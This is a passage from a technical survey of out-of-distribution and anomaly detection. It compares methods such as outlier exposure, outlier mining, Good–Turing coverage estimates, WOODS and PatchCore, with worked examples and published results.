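| CIFAR-100 | 0.672 | 0.693 | 0.779 |

Lee's team tuned a separate network for each collection of test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues instead used the default settings and a single network for all collections, since a user would not know which outliers to expect. The last column shows that adding photographs to generated images helps a lot, but it doesn't show how well photographs would do alone. Image generators have also improved a lot since 2018, so the difference might be smaller now.

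### Large collections of unrelated data

For their main experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues used data that anyone could download. The stand-ins for CIFAR came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web. For larger photographs they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and for text they used sentences from Wikipedia. They tested each classifier on several kinds of outlier from other collections:

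| Target data | AUROC without stand-ins | AUROC with stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.616 | 0.893 |

With a threshold that caught 95% of outliers, the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%.

The stand-ins did not have to resemble the test outliers. A house-number classifier got better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs after training on photographs of ordinary scenes and objects. It probably learned more about what house numbers have in common, which helps it detect many kinds of outlier.

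The variety of the stand-ins mattered more than their number. Drawing them from 50,000 of the 80 million photographs gave almost the same results as drawing them from the whole collection. In another test, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with stand-ins from CIFAR-100 and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds. The area rose from 78.5% with ten classes of stand-ins to 85.1% with 30, but only to 85.3% with 50.

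Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, trained detectors that treated one CIFAR-10 class as the target and the other nine as outliers. For training, they used CIFAR-100 in place of 80 Million Tiny Images, which its owners had withdrawn over offensive content. The average AUROC was 0.960, compared with 0.961 in earlier work that used the larger collection.

These tests probably overstate how well the detectors would handle an entirely new kind of object. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from the 80 million photographs, but probably left other photographs of the same kinds of object. A detector tested on CIFAR-100's pickup trucks may therefore have been trained on stand-ins that included other pickup trucks. Web photographs are less likely to show a new fault inside a pump.

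Stand-ins can also differ from the target data in ways that make training too easy. If all the film reviews are in lower case and all the Wikipedia sentences contain capital letters, a network can separate them without learning anything about film reviews. Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved significantly when they processed the Wikipedia text to resemble the target text.

### Mining and mixing

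Most stand-ins in a large collection are easy to reject, so training on them changes the detector very little. Outlier mining selects harder ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, combined it with an extra class and repeated these steps in each round of training:

1. Draw 400,000 random candidates from the collection.
2. Score them with the current detector and sort them from the most target-like to the least.
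3. Skip a fixed share of the most target-like candidates.
4. Train on the next 100,000.

Suppose eight candidates have outlier scores of 0.02, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Skipping the first eighth and taking the next quarter selects the candidates at 0.10 and 0.15. The candidate at 0.02 might be a target input that ended up in the collection by accident, and training on it as an outlier would teach the detector to reject targets.

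The best share to skip depended on the target. This table gives the average miss rate on six collections of outliers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of target images:

| Share skipped | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07% | 2.2% | 44.4% |
| 12.5% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 26.9% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| 75% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 38.6% |

The stand-ins were again the 80 million web photographs. Few of them resemble house numbers, so the hardest ones were safe to use as outliers for that dataset. For CIFAR, skipping some of the hardest helped because many of the photographs resemble CIFAR images.

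Chen and colleagues used held-out web photographs, not the test outliers, to choose what share to skip. They therefore skipped 12.5% for CIFAR-10 and 50% for CIFAR-100, although 12.5% would have been better for CIFAR-100 too. Even so, mining reduced the CIFAR-100 miss rate from 51.5% to 32.3%. Replacing the web photographs with ImageNet images reduced it further, to 15.5%, so the choice of collection mattered about as much as the selection within it.

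To explain why mining helps, they analyse a simple model in which the target data follow a d-dimensional Gaussian and the detector accepts everything inside a ball. Placing the centre of the ball accurately enough takes roughly d/γ² target samples, where γ measures the gap between targets and outliers. With enough stand-ins just outside the target region, it takes roughly d/γ⁴ target samples, which is 16 times fewer if γ is 4, ignoring constants. Distant stand-ins help much less, because even a badly placed ball excludes them. The proof assumes that the nearby stand-ins cover every direction around the target class.

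Hard stand-in outliers are not enough on their own. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave them more weight, detection improved for the hardest outliers but became slightly worse for simple ones, such as noise.

Mining also gives little protection against an opponent who can inspect the detector. Chen and colleagues made tiny changes to outlier images, calculated to make the detector accept them. A CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure missed 3.7% of the original outliers but 99.9% of the altered ones. A network trained with mining also missed 99.9% of the altered ones. When they also trained on stand-ins altered in this way, the miss rate on altered outliers fell to 20.6%.

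Mixing creates new stand-ins by taking weighted averages of existing ones, such as 60% of one photograph and 40% of another. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, which also provides the earlier bound on mismatched stand-ins, uses mixing to make a limited collection of stand-ins more varied.

Engineers can also mix stand-ins with target inputs to get examples near the boundary. Suppose targets lie between 3 and 7, and an engineer mixes a target at 5 with a stand-in at 15. Equal parts give 10, and three parts target to one part stand-in gives 7.5, just outside the target region. Nine parts to one gives 6, which is inside the region, so labelling it an outlier would be a mistake. No mixture of the two can represent an outlier at 1, because every mixture lies between 5 and 15.

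### A few real outliers

A team that has used a machine for some time may have recorded a few real outliers. In *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with a small wheeled robot that patrolled office and university corridors. The normal images showed tidy, empty corridors. The 16 types of anomaly included puddles, screws on the floor, open doors, passing people and an out-of-focus camera.

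They compressed each image to 128 features and fitted a flow model to the features of normal images. Trained without anomalies, the model had an AUROC of 0.73. Adding about 18,000 anomalous images and the penalty for density models described above to training raised the AUROC to 0.80. An ordinary two-class network trained on the same features reached only 0.73.

They also tried a classifier that recognized which of three environments an image came from, trained with outlier exposure to make it uncertain about anomalies. Its AUROC was 0.55, barely above chance. A likely reason is that a puddle does not make it harder to tell which corridor the robot is in.

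Even a few anomalies helped the flow model. Its AUROC was 0.75 with 64 anomalous images and levelled off after about 1,000. With fewer than 64 anomalous images, the two-class network did worse than the flow model trained on none.

Mantegazza and colleagues then varied the number of anomaly types in training from 1 to 12, choosing the types at random and repeating each test 30 times. Detection improved mostly on the types in the training data. Detection of the other types did not get worse on average, and it improved slightly when training included more than six types. Adding types therefore improved overall detection mainly by leaving fewer types unseen.

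### When known outliers make others harder to detect

An average over unseen anomaly types can hide large differences between them. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) measured the effect on each type separately by comparing detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on one type of anomaly, at the same intended false alarm rate.

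One dataset contained recordings of normal use and misuse of mobile phone frequencies, and another contained small pictures of clothing, with tops as the target class. The table summarizes what happened when they replaced Deep SVDD with Deep SAD, a version that also pushes known anomalies away from the centre:

| Target | Training anomaly | Easier to detect | Harder to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal radio use | NB-10ms, similar to the target | NB-10ms and NB-5ms, from almost 0% to over 93% | WB-nlos and WB-los, down by over 50% |
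| Normal radio use | WB-los, dissimilar | little change | little change |
| Tops | Shirts, similar | shirts and similar clothes, such as pullovers | some dissimilar classes |
| Tops | Sneakers, dissimilar | sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, to about 80% or more | little change |
| Tops | Shirts and sneakers | most classes | trousers |

In the first row, the original detector almost never caught NB-10ms signals but often caught the two WB types. After training on NB-10ms signals, it did much better on them and much worse on the WB types. A team that tested the detector only on anomalies the team had already recorded would see a large improvement. Ye and colleagues report similar patterns for all six detectors and all three datasets they studied.

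They suggest that anomalies similar to the target class change the scoring function more. A made-up example shows how this could harm detection of other types of anomaly. Suppose each input has two independent measurements, a and b, that each follow a standard normal distribution in the target class. A detector with the score a² + b² and a false alarm rate of 5% rejects scores above 6.0. After training on anomalies that differ from the target only in a, the score becomes 9a² + b². Target inputs now get higher scores too, so the rejection threshold must rise to about 35.6 to keep the false alarm rate at 5%.

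| Input (a, b) | Original detector | After training |
|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 0), like the training anomalies | 4.8, accept | 43.6, reject |
| (0, 4), another type | 16.0, reject | 16.0, accept |

The second input's score has not changed, but the detector now accepts it because the limit is higher. This effect is smaller when the training anomalies are very different from the target, since the original score already separates the two fairly well.

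Ye and colleagues trained with both shirts and sneakers as anomalies, in three ratios. Trousers, which are relatively unlike both, became harder to detect at every ratio. Adding a second type of anomaly reduced the problem without removing it.

A test with coloured digits, where the correct rule is known, shows a similar bias. Liznerski and colleagues defined the target class as all red digits, plus the digit 1 in any of seven colours. The anomalies were the other nine digits in the other six colours. A two-class network trained with coloured handwritten letters as stand-ins had an AUROC of 0.98. When they trained it on only blue real anomalies instead, the AUROC fell to 0.75.

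The blue digits were actual examples of the outliers in the test. The letters were not digits, but they came in all seven colours and many shapes. With only blue anomalies, a network can do well in training by rejecting any input that is blue and not a 1, but this rule accepts a yellow 8.

To see what the detector had learned, Liznerski and colleagues trained an image generator to change anomalies until the detector classified them as normal. The generator correctly turned anomalies into red digits or 1s when the detector had been trained on letters. But when the detector had been trained on blue anomalies, the results for other colours did not look like normal digits, which suggests that it had no useful boundary for those colours.

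Deep SVDD, which uses no outliers, had an average AUROC of 0.77 over seven similar tasks with coloured digits. Training on blue anomalies alone therefore seems to have worked about as well as training without any anomalies.

### Hamsters, flowers and the extra class

Two experiments with an extra class for outliers appear to contradict each other. In one, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. They then tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often misclassified hamsters and mice. They conclude that the method works only if the training outliers closely resemble the outliers that appear in use.

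(They measured resemblance with a language model's representations of the class names, which is a rough guide. The word "mouse" may be close to "keyboard" in text, but the mice in CIFAR-100 are animals.)

Shah trained a network to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. The stand-ins were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes that tend to fool classifiers. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers from three other collections. The table gives the AUROC for each, along with accuracy on the leaves, averaged over the five classes:

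| Method | Stand-ins | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | none | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 93.4% |
| Separate output for each class | none | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 | 94.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 1,600 | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 93.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 1,600 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 92.3% |
| Extra class | 1,600 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 94.4% |

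The extra class was almost perfect, though none of the test collections had appeared in training. Energy fine-tuning also did well. Without fine-tuning, the energy score had an AUROC of just 0.404 on flowers. (The baseline figure for flowers is uncertain, since Shah's text gives 0.58 instead of 0.415. The two add up to about 1, so one of them may come from reversed scores.)

The difference between the two experiments may have several causes. All five apple leaf categories show the same kind of object, so a network can reject most other things by learning what an apple leaf looks like. Keyboards and porcupines have very little in common, and features that separate both from cups and skyscrapers may not help separate porcupines from hamsters. Shah's stand-ins were also much more varied than two classes of object, and the network had already learned general visual features from ImageNet.

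The sources of the images may matter even more. Shah's leaf photographs all came from one dataset, while the stand-ins and the test outliers all came from others, so the network could have learned to recognize the style of the leaf photographs, such as their lighting, framing and background. Style would separate the leaf photographs from cars and flowers equally well, but not from a photograph of a leaf with an unfamiliar disease taken in the same orchard. In Li and colleagues' experiment, all the images came from CIFAR-100, so the network could not rely on differences between datasets.

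The original dataset allowed a harder test. It included rarer categories and leaves with more than one label, which Shah removed to simplify the task. Leaving one of these categories out of training and using it as the outlier class would have shown whether the extra class could detect a near outlier. The flowers were the closest outliers in the test, but a flower is much easier to tell from an apple leaf than one leaf disease is from another.

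Shah describes the extra class as an approximate "upper bound" and excludes it from the comparison because it requires labelled outliers during training. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images and also required them to be labelled as outliers. Training with the extra class used no additional information about the test outliers, so its result is not strictly an upper bound.

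The comparison also doesn't show that an extra class is better in general. A fair comparison would change only the loss, but Shah retrained the extra-class network from its ImageNet weights, while the networks for outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning started from the finished leaf classifier and learned at a much lower rate. The extra-class network also had a separate output for each class, which raised the AUROC on flowers from 0.415 to 0.794 without any outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found outlier exposure better than an extra class, but they used different data and networks.

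### The cost in accuracy

Training on stand-ins can make a classifier worse at recognizing target inputs whose appearance has changed. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure. They tested both on photographs from two other collections showing the same kinds of object, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and noise. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by over 10% across these tests. It also significantly reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

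The likely cause is the loss, which trains the network to be unsure about a wide range of images outside the training data. A foggy or unusual photograph of a truck may resemble those images more than it resembles the trucks in the training data. Outlier exposure did improve detection of new classes in most of the tests, though not of handwritten digits, which differ greatly from the stand-in photographs.

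Other experiments found little or no loss of accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that the effect on classification would be negligible, and in Shah's experiment, outlier exposure left accuracy almost unchanged. Both experiments mainly adjusted classifiers that were already trained, whereas Li and colleagues used outlier exposure throughout training. Shah measured accuracy only on ordinary leaf photographs, so outlier exposure may still reduce accuracy on leaves photographed in different weather or with a different camera.

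The settings can also determine whether the method works. With a high learning rate and a large λ, Shah's classifier began to give nearly equal probabilities to all five categories, even for apple leaves. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that training with outlier exposure from the start could work better than adjusting a finished classifier, but this did not converge reliably on Shah's smaller dataset. Outlier exposure worked only when Shah started from the finished classifier, lowered the learning rate and began with a period of ordinary classification training.

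## Estimating and learning the missing inputs from deployment data

Stand-in outliers are a guess about what a classifier will receive in use. Once deployed, the classifier receives real outliers, unlabeled and mixed with target inputs. Engineers can use this mixture to estimate how much their training data fail to cover and to train a better detector.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 random inputs from a classifier's daily use, an expert labels them, and 12 classes appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input belongs to a class not yet seen is

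classes seen exactly once / number of inputs = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

The sample's estimated coverage is therefore 98.8%. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

The estimate works because an input set aside at random from the 1,000 has a class missing from the other 999 only if it is one of the 12, which has a probability of 1.2%. The next input has almost the same chance of belonging to a missing class, since it comes from the same source and is not in the sample.

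A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new classes will appear in a further t × n inputs, where n is the size of the first sample:

tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

Φₖ is the number of classes seen exactly k times. If 12 classes appeared once, 5 appeared twice, 2 appeared three times and the rest appeared many times, the next 500 inputs (t = 0.5) should contain about 6 − 1.25 + 0.25 = 5 new classes. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) warns that this estimate can become unstable when t is above 1.

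Both estimates need labels that distinguish the outlier classes. If the expert put every unfamiliar input in a category called "other", that category would appear many times and the estimated chance of a new class would fall. The sample and future inputs must also be independent draws from the same distribution. If a broken sensor produces 30 unusual readings in a row, the fault looks like a common class even though it happened only once.

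The sample has to come from deployment, because a collector's choices would distort the counts. For example, a training set with 100 photographs of each of ten classes has no class that appears only once, so the formula gives 0%, no matter what else the camera might photograph in deployment.

Small samples give unstable estimates. In an example from Vipulanandan and colleagues, a language model answered the same question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared once, so the estimated chance of a new meaning was 20%. If four had appeared once, the estimate would have been 27%. They propose a correction that moves the estimate toward 50% when meanings that appear once dominate the sample, but here it only changed 20% to 20.4%. In their simulations, the corrected formula was about as accurate as the original.

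According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the expected squared error is at most about 0.618/n for n inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the typical error is up to 2.5 percentage points, and it should be smaller if most classes appear many times in the sample. The relative error can still be large if the unseen share is tiny. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator brings the relative error to zero for every distribution, even with unlimited data.

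### Measuring misses by subtraction

The Good–Turing estimate does not show whether a detector would catch the new classes. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) estimates the miss rate without any labelled outliers. In its example, a classifier identifies insects in freshwater samples. Some specimens belong to species absent from the training data, and scientists may have a reasonable idea of how many such specimens there are.

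The method needs a clean sample of targets, an unlabelled mixture of targets and outliers, and the share π of outliers in the mixture. For any outlier score s, let F(s) be the share of inputs that score s or less. Then

F_mixture(s) = (1 − π) F_target(s) + π F_outlier(s)

and rearranging gives

F_outlier(s) = (F_mixture(s) − (1 − π) F_target(s)) / π

If the detector accepts scores up to s, F_outlier(s) is its miss rate. In this made-up example, π is 10%:

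| Accept scores up to | Clean targets accepted | Mixture accepted | Outliers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 72.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 87% | 15% |
| 4 | 99% | 93.1% | 40% |

In the middle row, accepted targets make up 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% of the mixture. The remaining 1.5 percentage points of accepted inputs must be outliers, which is 15% of the 10 points that outliers make up.

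Liu and colleagues use the highest threshold that keeps the estimated miss rate at or below a chosen limit q. If q is 5%, the threshold is 2 and the false alarm rate is 20%. A poor detector can meet the same limit on misses, but only with more false alarms.

### How the sample size grows as outliers become rare

Dividing by π magnifies sampling errors. If the mixture figure in the middle row were 88% instead of 87%, the estimated miss rate would rise from 15% to 25%. If π were 1%, the same one-point error would change the estimate by 100 points.

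Liu and colleagues prove that the true miss rate is at most q + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the clean sample and the mixture each contain more than

n = ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − π)/π)²

inputs. They call this a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". The table shows the result with ε and δ both at 5%:

| Share of outliers | Inputs needed in each sample | Outliers in the mixture |
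|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 315,000 | 31,500 |
| 1% | 35 million | 346,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.5 billion | 3.5 million |

When outliers are rare, a tenfold drop in their share raises the number of inputs needed about 100-fold. Target data alone cannot provide such a guarantee without assumptions about where the outliers are. The main assumption here is that future outliers come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, although their share may change.

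The bound is loose, and much smaller samples can work. Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with nine measurements, shifting three or four of them in each outlier. They set q to 2% and repeated each test 100 times. These are the average miss rates:

| Share of outliers | 100 inputs per sample | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.0% | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
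| 50% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

A mixture of 100 inputs with a 1% share of outliers contains only one outlier on average, so it is not surprising that the threshold was often wrong.

The share of outliers, π, is usually unknown. An upper limit on π is enough for the guarantee to hold, provided that outliers tend to score higher than targets. On six real datasets, overestimating π by at most one percentage point reduced misses by one to five points but increased false alarms by one to 34 points.

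The scores alone give only a lower limit on π. In the top row of the made-up example, the detector accepts 72.5% of the mixture and 80% of clean targets. If it rejects every outlier, outliers make up 1 − 72.5/80 = 9.4% of the mixture. Their share could be much higher if some of them score like targets. Liu and colleagues had no method that guaranteed an upper limit, and suggested using expert knowledge or inspecting part of the mixture.

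### Semi-supervised novelty detection

Subtraction sets the threshold for an existing score, but the same two samples can also be used to learn the score. This approach is called semi-supervised novelty detection. If p is the density of targets and q(x) the density of outliers, then

mixture density / target density = 1 − π + π × q(x)/p(x)

The right-hand side rises with q(x)/p(x), the ideal outlier score. A classifier trained to separate the mixture from clean targets therefore ranks inputs correctly if it estimates this ratio well, even if most of the mixture examples are targets.

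The differences become harder to detect as π falls. Suppose outliers are ten times as dense as targets at one input and a tenth as dense at another. The ratios are 1.9 and 0.91 if π is 10%, but 1.09 and 0.991 if π is 1%.

Another way to use the mixture is to fix the false alarm rate and accept as little of the mixture as possible. If two detectors both reject 5% of targets, and one accepts 87% of the mixture while the other accepts 90%, the first must miss fewer outliers. This comparison does not require knowing π. If π is 10%, the first detector misses 15% of outliers and the second misses 45%.

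### WOODS

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, applied this idea to neural networks that also classify the targets. Their method, WOODS, looks for the network that accepts the smallest share of the mixture, subject to two constraints:

- it rejects at most a share α of the clean targets
- its classification error on the known classes is at most τ

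Error counts do not change smoothly with the network's weights, so WOODS replaces them with smooth losses based on the energy score. It adds a penalty for breaking either constraint and increases the penalty's weight if the network keeps breaking that constraint.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that the detector's loss on outliers approaches the best available value as the sample sizes grow, with an error term proportional to 1/π. The proof requires limits on the network's flexibility. They acknowledge that large networks can fit even random labels, and rely on features of training, such as a penalty on large weights, to limit that flexibility.

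They trained WOODS on half of CIFAR-100's training images and mixed the other half with outliers, which made up 10% of the mixture. The table compares the miss rates, with the threshold set to accept 95% of targets, when the mixture contained the same kind of outlier as the test and when it contained random web photographs instead:

| Test outliers | Energy score, no mixture | WOODS, web photographs in mixture | WOODS, test kind in mixture |
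|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.8% | 71.7% | 0.5% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 61.4% | 17.9% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 80.6% | 64.2% | 37.9% |

Most of the improvement came from having the same kinds of outliers in the mixture as in the test. Web photographs used as stand-ins helped modestly. The figures may also overstate how well the method would work for a real user, because Katz-Samuels and colleagues used some known outliers for validation. On Shah's apple leaves, where the mixture and the test had different outliers, WOODS had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.87.

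### Filtering the mixture first

Several later methods pick out likely outliers from the mixture and then train a detector to separate them from clean targets. Du, Fang and colleagues introduced one such method, SAL (Separate And Learn), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) and proved limits on its filtering errors.

*LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives every input in the mixture the same new label, "other", and trains a network on the mixture and the labelled targets together. The label is correct for outliers, so the network learns it easily. A cat in the mixture gets a label that conflicts with the labelled cats, so the network's loss on that image tends to stay high. LoD then averages each image's loss over training, divides the averages into two clusters and treats the low-loss cluster as outliers.

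An input's gradient describes how it would change the network's weights in training. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) compares the median gradient of the mixture with the average gradient of clean targets, and repeatedly removes the inputs whose removal brings these two gradients closest together. The removed inputs become the training outliers.

In the next table, outliers make up half of each mixture, and the test outliers are of the same kind as those in the mixture. The first column uses CIFAR-100 as the target and averages over five other image collections. The other two columns show harder tests, in which targets and outliers are different classes from the same collection.

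| Method | Miss rate, other collections | Miss rate, within CIFAR-10 | Miss rate, within TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOODS | 6.7% | 17.9% | 70.6% |
| Medix | 5.4% | not tested | not tested |
| SAL | 1.4% | 12.8% | 48.2% |
| LoD | 1.1% | 2.3% | 46.4% |

Abbas and colleagues describe Medix as better than all the methods they compared, but left out SAL. LoD did best in all three columns, yet it still missed almost half of the TinyImageNet outliers. Raising those outliers' share of the mixture to 90% reduced LoD's miss rate only to 45.2%, so a shortage of outliers was probably not the main problem.

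Medix also did much worse on unfamiliar outliers. It missed 0.2% of house numbers when the mixture contained house numbers, but 41.3% when the mixture contained web photographs. WOODS missed 69.4% with the web photographs, so the choice of method still matters when the outliers change.

The theoretical guarantee for Medix is weak at realistic outlier shares. The upper bound on the share of outliers that the filter fails to remove includes the term (1 − π)/(2π), where π is the share of outliers in the mixture. This term is 50% when π is 50%, but 450% when π is 10%, which makes the bound meaningless because a share cannot exceed 100%. Medix may still work in such cases, but the theorem does not show that it will.

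### Labelling rejected inputs and retraining

A user can also have an expert label the inputs that the detector rejects, then retrain with the new classes. This improves coverage of the kinds of inputs that have already arrived, but the labeled outliers are a biased sample because the expert never sees the ones the detector accepts.

Suppose 10,000 inputs include 100 outliers, and the detector rejects 60 of them along with 500 targets. The expert labels the 560 rejected inputs and finds the 60 outliers. The other 40 are among the 9,440 accepted inputs, and if the detector always accepts their class, retraining on rejected inputs will never include it. A Good–Turing estimate from rejected inputs likewise applies only to future rejections. Labelling 500 random accepted inputs would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 40 missed outliers.

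Labelling methods designed for other purposes may avoid the outliers. Lyu and Beksi choose images for labelling in repeated rounds, retraining the classifier after each one. They first discard images with high energy, which probably belong to unknown classes, and then choose from the rest partly by how uncertain the classifier is about them. This saves labelling effort if the aim is to recognise the known classes better, but a user who wants to discover new classes should send some of the discarded images to the expert instead.

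Retraining on the outliers found so far can also make other kinds of outlier harder to detect, as Ye and colleagues observed with radio signals and clothing. They extend the bound of Liu and colleagues to the difference in detection rate between two detectors. The number of labelled inputs needed to estimate this difference again grows roughly with 1/π², so confirming that retraining helped is hard when outliers are rare.

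### Detectors that update themselves

Some detectors learn from their own decisions instead of an expert's. For example, a detector may store the most unusual inputs in a dictionary of suspected outliers and give higher outlier scores to new inputs that resemble them. If a batch contains no outliers, the detector stores unusual targets. Similar targets then get higher scores, which makes the detector more likely to store them too.

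Balachandran (2026) models this feedback in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Let ρ be the share of dictionary entries that are really targets, and let a + bρ be the probability that the next entry is a target. If b is below 1, ρ settles at a/(1 − b). With a = 0.02, that is 4% if b is 0.5 but 40% if b is 0.95. Balachandran measured an overall b of about 0.95. When outliers arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of inputs, more than 90% of dictionary entries ended up being targets, and AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than if the detector had never updated.

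The proposed remedy is to compare candidates with a fixed set of clean targets instead of the dictionary. This kept the share of targets in the dictionary at about 11% or less, but the cleaner dictionary did not improve detection over leaving the detector unchanged.

Balachandran also proves a limit on what unlabelled data can reveal when the targets may drift. Suppose a detector may reject at most 10% of targets, and 145 of 1,000 inputs look unusual. There are two possible explanations:

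| Explanation | Unusual targets | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| The targets have drifted | 145 | 0 |
| Outliers have arrived | 95 | 50 |

If the outliers look just like the unusual targets, the unlabelled data are the same in both cases. The detector can reject at most 100 of the 145 inputs because they might all be targets, so on average it catches at most 69% (100/145) of any outliers among them. An expert could tell which explanation was right by labelling some of the 145.

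Drift also affects the subtraction method, which needs clean data that represent the current targets. If the targets have changed since the clean sample was collected, the calculation may attribute the change to outliers.

### Rare outliers, costly first appearances and opponents

Collecting deployment data is least useful when there are many outlier classes and each is very rare. Suppose 1,000 outlier classes each account for one input in 100,000, or 1% of inputs in total. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about 95 of these classes, roughly 90 of them exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of inputs from unseen classes would be about 0.9%, which is correct. But even if retraining made the detector perfect on all 95 classes, about 905 would remain unseen, so the share of future inputs from unseen classes would fall only from 1% to 0.9%.

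Deployment data also arrive too late if the first outlier does serious damage. Liu and colleagues note that when outliers are rare, a higher miss rate may be acceptable in some applications, but not where a single miss is a serious threat. There, they see little choice but to collect more data or accept more false alarms. An engineer could collect some of this data by running the classifier alongside the existing inspection process before relying on its decisions. However, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 inputs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 10,000.

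An opponent can make past outliers a poor guide to future ones. Liu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not suit such cases, because it assumes outliers keep coming from one distribution. For example, a fraudster who learns that inspectors can detect soybean oil in olive oil may switch to another adulterant. The inspectors' estimated miss rate would still be correct for soybean oil but would not apply to the new adulterant.

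## Industrial inspection and fault detection

Factories seldom face an opponent who adapts to the detector. Normal operation gives them plenty of target data, but faults are much harder to sample. If a line makes 5,000 parts a day and one in 1,000 is defective, it produces about five defective parts a day, and a type of defect that accounts for 1% of them appears about once every 20 days. Engineers can scratch or bend good parts on purpose, but only in ways they think of, and provoking a fault in a compressor or a chemical reactor may destroy the equipment.

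### Photographs of defect-free products

Visual inspection is meant to catch faults early and keep defective products from reaching customers. According to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), people have traditionally done this work, but they get tired and their attention lapses.

The best-known benchmark for automated industrial inspection is MVTec AD, which covers ten objects, such as screws and bottles, and five textures, such as leather and carpet. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023) reports 73 types of defect in the dataset's 5,354 images. The training images, about 240 per category on average, show no defects. The other 1,725 images form the test set, which includes both good and defective examples.

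Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced PatchCore, which stores a memory of what small patches of good products look like. It works as follows:

1. Pass each training image through a network pretrained on ImageNet, and take features from its middle layers. The last layers are too specialized in recognizing ImageNet's objects.
2. Average each patch's features with those of its neighbours, and store the result.
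3. Keep a small part of this memory, chosen so that no discarded patch is far from a kept one.
4. For a new image, find the distance from each patch to the nearest stored patch. The largest of these distances is the basis of the image's outlier score.

With 200 to 300 training images, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), step 2 produces some 200,000 patches. Step 3 looks for the subset M_C of the full memory M that minimizes

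max over m in M of (min over n in M_C of ‖m − n‖)

PatchCore repeatedly adds the patch farthest from those already chosen, because finding an exact solution would take too long. Suppose five patches have a single feature, with values of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0, and only two can be kept. Starting from 1.0, the method adds 5.0. A random pair would include 5.0 only 40% of the time, and without it the detector would probably mistake a rare but normal patch for a defect.

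Using the largest distance makes the score sensitive to a scratch that covers a single patch. It also creates many opportunities for false alarms, because an image can have 784 patches. If each patch of a good product had a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, about 7.5% of good products would trigger an alarm.

PatchCore also raises the anomaly score if the nearest stored patch is far from other stored patches. This makes it stricter where normal examples are sparse, whereas the one-sided nearest-neighbour rule for solvents was more lenient there. Target data alone cannot show which approach is better.

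### Where inspection scores stand

PatchCore reached an AUROC of up to 0.996 on MVTec AD in 2021 without training on any defects, which left little room for improvement. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) report in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that the best methods on the older benchmarks often differ by less than one percentage point in AU-PRO, a measure of how well a method outlines each defect.

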